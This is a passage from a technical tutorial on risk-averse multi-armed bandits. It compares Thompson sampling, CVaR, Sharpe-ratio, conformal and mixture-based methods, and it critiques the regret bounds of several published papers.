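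3. Give every policy the same chance to tune its bonus, and tune on different data from the test. Show the results for several values of c, including the one that the theory requires.
4. Use many runs. Report the pull counts and the arm-based regret, and keep the variance within runs separate from the variance across runs.
5. Include simple baselines. These should include each arm held throughout, a random choice in every round, and a fixed mix with the same volatility as the policy. If all returns are public, add a policy that learns from every arm each day and doesn't explore.
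6. Let the policy use only information available before each decision. Delay regime signals by a day, and refit any model using past data alone.
7. Subtract trading costs and report the number of switches.
8. Test more than one history. Other markets and starting dates help, as does resampling blocks of consecutive days, which preserves periods of high volatility better than shuffling single days.
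9. Show the results for each year. If the advantage disappears when one crash is left out, the test has mostly measured where the policy was during that crash.

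## When to use another algorithm or another measure of risk

If MV-UCB1 explores too much but the designer is happy with its score, they can keep the score and change the algorithm. If the score doesn't match what the user means by risk, a better algorithm will only find the wrong arm sooner, so the designer has to replace the score.

### Less exploration with the same kind of score

Thompson sampling explores by using random draws instead of an exploration bonus. In each round, the policy draws a plausible mean and variance for every arm, based on the arm's rewards so far, and pulls the arm whose draws give the best score. The draws vary widely for an arm with few pulls, so that arm sometimes has the best score.

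Zhu and Tan designed three versions for Gaussian arms. Their main one, MVTS, works as follows, where S_i is the sum of squared deviations of arm i's rewards from their mean:

1. Pull every arm once.
2. For each arm, draw a precision τ (one divided by the variance) from a Gamma distribution with shape (N_i + 1)/2 and rate (1 + S_i)/2.
3. Draw a mean θ from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ̂_i and variance 1/N_i.
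4. Pull the arm with the largest ρ̃θ − 1/τ, update its numbers and return to step 2.

Of the other two versions, MTS draws only the mean at random and is meant for large ρ̃, while VTS draws only the precision and is meant for small ρ̃. The printed pseudocode of MTS subtracts 1 + S_i where it should subtract an estimate of the variance; dividing that term by the number of pulls corrects this. For arms that pay only 0 or 1, a fourth version draws only the probability of a 1.

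To use MV-UCB1's score, a designer could change step 4 to ρθ − (1 − ρ)/√τ, although Zhu and Tan's theorems don't cover this.

At round 10,000, the UCB1 bonus is 4.3/√N_i, while MVTS's sampled mean typically shifts at random by only 1/√N_i. MVTS also avoids falsely estimating zero variance, because the 1 in the rate acts like an extra squared deviation. After two identical rewards, for example, the sampled variance is typically about 0.33.

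That imaginary deviation makes the policy sensitive to the reward unit. For the equal split of funds in Cuonzo and Deliu's data, the typical sampled variance after 600 pulls would be about 25 times the true one, and the random shifts in the mean would be over 100 times the largest difference between the arms' mean returns. Zhu and Tan assume variances of at most 1, and the policy works best when they aren't far below 1. Expressing the returns as percentages multiplies them by 100 and raises the equal split's variance to about 0.69, but ρ̃ must then be multiplied by 100 too.

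### How good are the Thompson sampling bounds?

For large T, Zhu and Tan's theorem limits MVTS's pulls of a worse arm i to about

max{ 2/d_i², 1/h(σ_i²/σ_*²) } · log T, with h(x) = (x − 1 − log x)/2,

where d_i is again the difference in means and σ_* the best arm's standard deviation. If only variance counts, the limit depends only on the second expression. For Gaussian arms with the variances of A and C, it is about 0.16 log T, or 1.5 pulls of C over 10,000 rounds, plus terms that grow more slowly. The number is so small because the policy knows the rewards are Gaussian, and a Gaussian arm with sixteen times the variance gives itself away after very few rewards.

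The general formula can't be right, however, when one arm has the higher mean and the other the lower variance, because it doesn't contain the score gap. Take Gaussian arms with the means and variances of A and C, and set ρ̃ to 0.49, so that A is better by 0.003. The formula allows about 22 log T pulls of C. But C would be the best arm if its mean were just over 0.006 higher, and a policy needs at least about 8,500 log T pulls of C to rule that out reliably.

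The error arises where the proof adds the chance that the worse arm's sampled mean reaches the best arm's mean to the chance that its sampled variance falls to the best arm's variance. Both chances shrink only if the worse arm has a lower mean and a higher variance. C's mean is higher than A's, so the first chance never shrinks. Regret of order log T is still plausible in such cases, but with a constant that grows as the gap closes.

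Zhu and Tan's simulations are more encouraging. They used the fifteen Gaussian arms from the earlier benchmark, with 30,000 rounds and 500 runs. VTS had the lowest regret at ρ̃ = 0.001 and MTS at ρ̃ = 1,000, and MVTS stayed close to the better of the two at both values. All three performed similarly at ρ̃ = 1. MVTS beat MV-LCB at every ρ̃ tested, from 0.001 to 1,000. Some of this advantage probably comes from MV-LCB's oversized bonus, and some from testing on Gaussian arms, which MVTS was designed for. MVTS is still the first alternative to try when rewards are roughly Gaussian.

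### When the shape of the rewards is unknown

NPTS, a different kind of Thompson sampling that Chang and Tan proposed in 2022, needs no assumption about the shape of the reward distribution. It gives each arm's past rewards random weights that add up to 1, calculates the arm's score from the weighted rewards, and pulls the arm with the highest score. For rewards in [0, 1], each arm's history also includes one imaginary reward of 1, called the anchor.

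*Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* (Chang, 2026) states that the regret of its Thompson sampling policy matches the theoretical minimum for long runs, including the constant in front of log T. The theorem requires a single best arm and a risk measure that changes continuously with the reward distribution. The standard deviation meets the continuity requirement for rewards in [0, 1], so the result covers MV-UCB1's score at every ρ below 1, including low values where the usual UCB1 argument fails. Regret here is arm-based, so it leaves out exploration risk.

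The theorem also requires a bounded density, which excludes any arm that pays some exact amount with positive probability, such as arm C or cash. The policy has to store every reward and randomly reweight all of them in every round. Over 10,000 rounds this takes about 50 million random weights, which is manageable, but the computation grows with the square of the horizon.

For unbounded rewards with sub-Gaussian tails, Chang drops the anchor, since there is no highest possible reward, and states the same result. The theorem can't hold as stated. Suppose the best arm's only reward so far is very low. All the weight falls on that one reward, so the arm's sampled score is the same low number in every round. The other arms' sampled scores settle near their true scores, and with positive probability they never drop low enough for the best arm to be pulled again. In those runs the regret grows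 in proportion to T, so the expected regret does too. More initial pulls make such runs rarer but don't eliminate them. A designer should keep the anchor and use a range that the rewards are very unlikely to leave.

### When only bad outcomes count as risk

Because the standard deviation counts gains as well as losses, it can't distinguish these two arms:

- the rare-loss arm pays 0.60 with probability 0.9 and 0.10 otherwise
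- the rare-gain arm pays 0.50 with probability 0.9 and 1.00 otherwise

Both arms have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so every mean-variance score ranks them equally, but most risk-averse people would prefer the arm with the rare gain.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) can distinguish them. At level α, it is the average of the worst α share of outcomes. For the rare-loss arm, half of the worst 20% of outcomes are 0.10 and half are 0.60, so its CVaR at the 20% level is 0.35.

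| Level α | Rare-loss arm | Rare-gain arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.55 | 0.55 |

At the 100% level, CVaR equals the mean. Between 50% and 100%, it ranks the rare-loss arm higher, so it reflects a dislike of rare losses only when the level is fairly low. CVaR never ranks a dominating arm below the arm it dominates, but it can rank them equally. For example, at the 10% level, a free ticket that wins 1% of the time ties with a certain payoff of zero.

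CVaR at a low level ignores most of an arm's reward distribution. A natural compromise is ρ times the mean plus (1 − ρ) times the CVaR, which keeps the familiar mixing parameter and ranks every dominated arm below the arm that dominates it as long as ρ is above zero. Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan studied a combination of this kind in 2019 for the related task of identifying the best arm.

Dey, Bhore and Ghosh (2026) point out in *Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits* that CVaR hides disasters when its level is too high. If an arm pays 0.60 in 99% of rounds and nothing in the rest, its CVaR at 10% is 0.54, because nine tenths of the worst 10% of outcomes still pay 0.60. They instead use cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice that replaces probabilities with distorted weights. Under one common weighting, a 1% chance counts as about 8%, which gives the rare-loss arm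 a value of about 0.40 and the rare-gain arm about 0.60. The weighting inflates rare gains as much as rare losses, so it is better suited to imitating human preferences than to simply avoiding disasters.

### Policies for CVaR

MARAB, from Galichet, Sebag and Teytaud (2014), in *Exploration vs Exploitation vs Safety*, estimates an arm's CVaR by averaging its lowest ⌈αN_i⌉ rewards, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. It pulls the arm with the largest

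estimated CVaR − C√( log⌈αt⌉ / ⌈αN_i⌉ ).

The minus sign makes the policy pessimistic, so if two arms have the same estimated CVaR, it chooses the one it has pulled more often. It still explores at first, because an arm's estimate is its lowest reward until it has about 1/α pulls, and the lowest reward can only fall. But the policy may never return to an arm that starts badly. Suppose the best arm has a CVaR of 0.40 and its first reward is 0.20. Its estimate stays at 0.20 until it is pulled again, which may never happen if another arm's estimate settles at 0.35.

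Galichet and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they prove a logarithmic bound only for the limiting policy that always pulls the arm with the highest minimum reward so far. The bound is on ordinary regret and assumes that the arm with the highest minimum also has the highest mean, so it doesn't cover any problem in which the user has to give up average reward for safety.

In simulations with 20 arms and 2,000 or 4,000 rounds, a well-tuned UCB policy had the lowest ordinary regret, MARAB came close and MV-LCB did worst. MV-LCB also did worst on a battery-management problem, both in regret and in avoiding low rewards. These results are little evidence about variance as a measure of risk, because the policy could do little except pull all the arms about equally. With ρ̃ = 2 and 100 pulls per arm, MV-LCB's bonus is about 1.9, and no two scores can differ by more than 2. MARAB worked best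 with C = 0.001, which practically removes its confidence term.

Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi's U-UCB policy is an optimistic alternative for CVaR and many other risk measures. It applies the measure to each arm's observed rewards and adds a bonus for estimation error. The bonus depends on how much the measure can change when the reward distribution changes slightly.

For CVaR with rewards in [0, 1], the bonus can be derived from the error in the estimated probability that a reward is at most x. With N rewards, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the chance that this error exceeds ε for some x by 2 exp(−2Nε²), which has the same exponent as Hoeffding's inequality. An error of ε changes the CVaR at level α by at most ε/α, so the bonus has to be about 1/α times that of UCB1. At a level of 10%, it is ten times as large, and resolving the same gap takes a hundred times as many pulls.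 A bound designed for CVaR can do better. The worst tenth of N rewards contains N/10 rewards, so the error should be closer to √10, or about 3.2, times that of a mean.

NPTS also works with CVaR, and in Chang's simulation with two continuous arms its regret stayed close to the theoretical minimum. But no method can estimate a tail without rewards from it, and at a level of 5%, the CVaR estimate for an arm with 100 pulls uses only five rewards.

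### When a ratio is more natural than a difference

A weighted difference between reward and risk requires the user to choose how much weight to give risk. The Sharpe ratio avoids this by ranking arms on reward per unit of risk. It suits an investor who will combine the chosen fund with cash to set the overall level of risk. If cash pays nothing, the fund with the highest ratio gives the highest mean for any volatility the investor chooses. This argument doesn't apply to medical treatments, because a patient can't combine part of a treatment with an equivalent of cash.

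Ratios also give misleading rankings when means are negative. If two funds both lose 0.10 on average, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.50, their ratios are −1 and −0.2, so the more volatile fund ranks first. A weighted difference always ranks the steadier of two arms with the same mean higher.

Shah and colleagues designed a policy, SRTS, for their own ratio, μ/(L₀ + ρσ²). It draws a mean θ and a precision τ exactly as MVTS does and pulls the arm with the largest θ/(L₀ + ρ/τ). At ρ = 0 it ranks arms by their means. As ρ grows, the ranking approaches that of μ/σ², so the mean always affects the ranking, whereas it has no effect on a mean-variance score at ρ = 0. The theory requires L₀ to be smaller than every arm's variance. The designer doesn't know those variances in advance, and the requirement can't be met if one arm is cash, which has zero variance.

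Shah and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of order log T. Their upper bound splits errors in the mean and variance as Zhu and Tan's does, and has the same problem when the worse arm has the higher mean. Two arms with equal ratios but different means also cause exploration risk here.

Shah and colleagues tested SRTS on ten of the fifteen benchmark arms, with 20,000 rounds and 500 runs. It had lower regret than U-UCB and another confidence-bound policy at every ρ from 0.001 to 1,000. The regret of all three fell as ρ rose. A large ρ pushes every arm's ratio towards zero, so the gaps between the arms eventually shrink, although Shah and colleagues attribute the fall in regret to wider gaps. The policies' regret can therefore be compared only at the same ρ.

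### Splitting wealth instead of weighting a score

Huo and Fu (2017), in *Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandit Problem with Application to Portfolio Selection*, use a mixing parameter to divide an investor's money rather than to combine a mean with a penalty. One part goes into the single asset that UCB1 selects, and the rest goes into the portfolio with the lowest estimated CVaR, which here is the average loss on the worst 5% of days.

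If all the money is in the first part, the investor follows UCB1 and ignores risk. If it is all in the second, the bandit policy has no influence, and the investor ignores expected return except as far as it affects the tail. In between, the parameter limits the CVaR of the combination, which ρ does not do in MV-UCB1, because the CVaR of a combination is never worse than the weighted average of the CVaRs of its parts. Suppose the UCB1 asset loses 4% on average on its worst days and the safe portfolio loses 1.5%. An investor with 30% in the UCB1 asset and 70% in the safe portfolio then loses at most 2.25% on average on the combination's worst days.

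The method also restores diversification, and Huo and Fu increase it by choosing the assets beforehand. They link stocks in a tree according to their correlations and keep those on the periphery. In a test on 30 large American stocks during September and October 2008, an equal investment in ten such stocks had a median daily return of −0.70%, compared with −0.95% for all thirty.

The safe portfolio requires return data on every asset, so the method doesn't work when the policy sees only the reward of the arm it pulls. UCB1's regret bound covers only the part of the money that UCB1 invests, and the returns used for that part must be rescaled to suit UCB1's exploration bonus.

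### Mixing the ends of a prediction interval

Cuonzo and Deliu's main proposal, conformal bandits, uses conformal prediction to build an interval for each arm from past data, without assuming a particular distribution. The interval should contain the arm's next reward with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The policy ranks arms by a weighted average of the interval's two ends.

With all the weight on the lower end, it chooses the arm with the best bad outcome. With all the weight on the upper end, it chooses the arm with the best good outcome, which favours volatile arms. This is a major difference from MV-UCB1, which ignores volatility at its upper extreme. If the interval has midpoint m and half-width r, and the upper end has weight w, the average is

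m + (2w − 1)r.

A wider interval counts against an arm only when w is below 1/2, so a setting of 0.7, which is mildly cautious in MV-UCB1, is risk-seeking here. For Gaussian rewards and a 90% interval, the half-width is about 1.64σ, so w ≈ 0.20 gives the same ranking as MV-UCB1's score at ρ = 0.5. The most cautious setting, w = 0, is only as cautious as ρ ≈ 0.38 in MV-UCB1.

The ranking does respect dominance between intervals. If both ends of one arm's interval are at least as high as those of another's, the first arm's weighted average is at least as high for every w. A fair coin that pays 0 or 1 has the interval from 0 to 1, so it never ranks below an arm that always pays 0.

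Conformal bandits don't yet have a regret theorem. Their coverage guarantee applies to the next reward and doesn't limit how often the policy pulls a worse arm. Cautious settings, where w is low, also raise the same concern as MARAB because they penalize wide intervals, which rarely pulled arms tend to have.

### When no single arm is best

All the methods so far, except Huo and Fu's, are designed to find one best arm. *Risk-sensitive Bandits* (Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) shows that for some measures of risk, a mixture of arms is better than any one arm. One example is the Gini deviation, half the average distance between two independent rewards. If the reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the Gini deviation is p(1 − p).

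Their objective is to maximize this deviation. A coin that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4, and 0 otherwise, has a deviation of 0.24. With probability 0.9, the deviation is 0.09. Pulling the first coin in 80% of rounds and the second in 20% gives a reward of 1 half the time, for a deviation of 0.25. The mixture has a higher deviation than either coin alone because switching between them adds spread.

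This doesn't affect mean-variance scores, because no fixed mixture of arms can beat the best arm under either penalty. The same is true of CVaR. Tatlı and colleagues note that variance and the Sharpe ratio are outside the class of measures they study.

A ceiling on volatility is different, and more likely to come up in practice. Suppose an investor wants the highest mean with a standard deviation of at most 0.30 over the whole reward sequence. Among the earlier arms, B is the best single choice, with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.27. Pulling C in 16% of rounds and B in the rest raises the standard deviation to almost exactly 0.30 and the mean to 0.674, which is higher than a policy that settles on one arm can reach under this ceiling.

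Learning a mixture is harder than finding the best arm, because the policy must estimate the right shares and then keep to them. Tatlı and colleagues' UCB version first explores every arm for a fixed fraction of the run. It then repeatedly estimates the best shares and pulls whichever arm is furthest below its target share. Their guarantees don't cover a limit on volatility, but a designer could use the same tracking rule with such a limit.

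### Matching the method to the need

| Need | Method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance score with less exploration, roughly Gaussian rewards | MVTS | Sensitive to the reward unit |
| Any continuous score, bounded rewards of unknown shape | NPTS with its anchor | Stores and reweights every reward |
| Protection against bad outcomes only | CVaR with U-UCB or NPTS | Few rewards inform the tail |
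| Imitating how people weigh rare events | Cumulative prospect theory | Inflates rare gains too |
| A fund to combine with cash | Sharpe ratio with SRTS | Misranks arms with negative means |
| A diversified portfolio with limited tail risk | Huo and Fu's split | Needs data on every asset |
| Ranking by likely good and bad outcomes | Conformal bandits | No regret theorem |
| Highest mean under a volatility ceiling for the whole run | A mixture of arms | Has to learn the shares |
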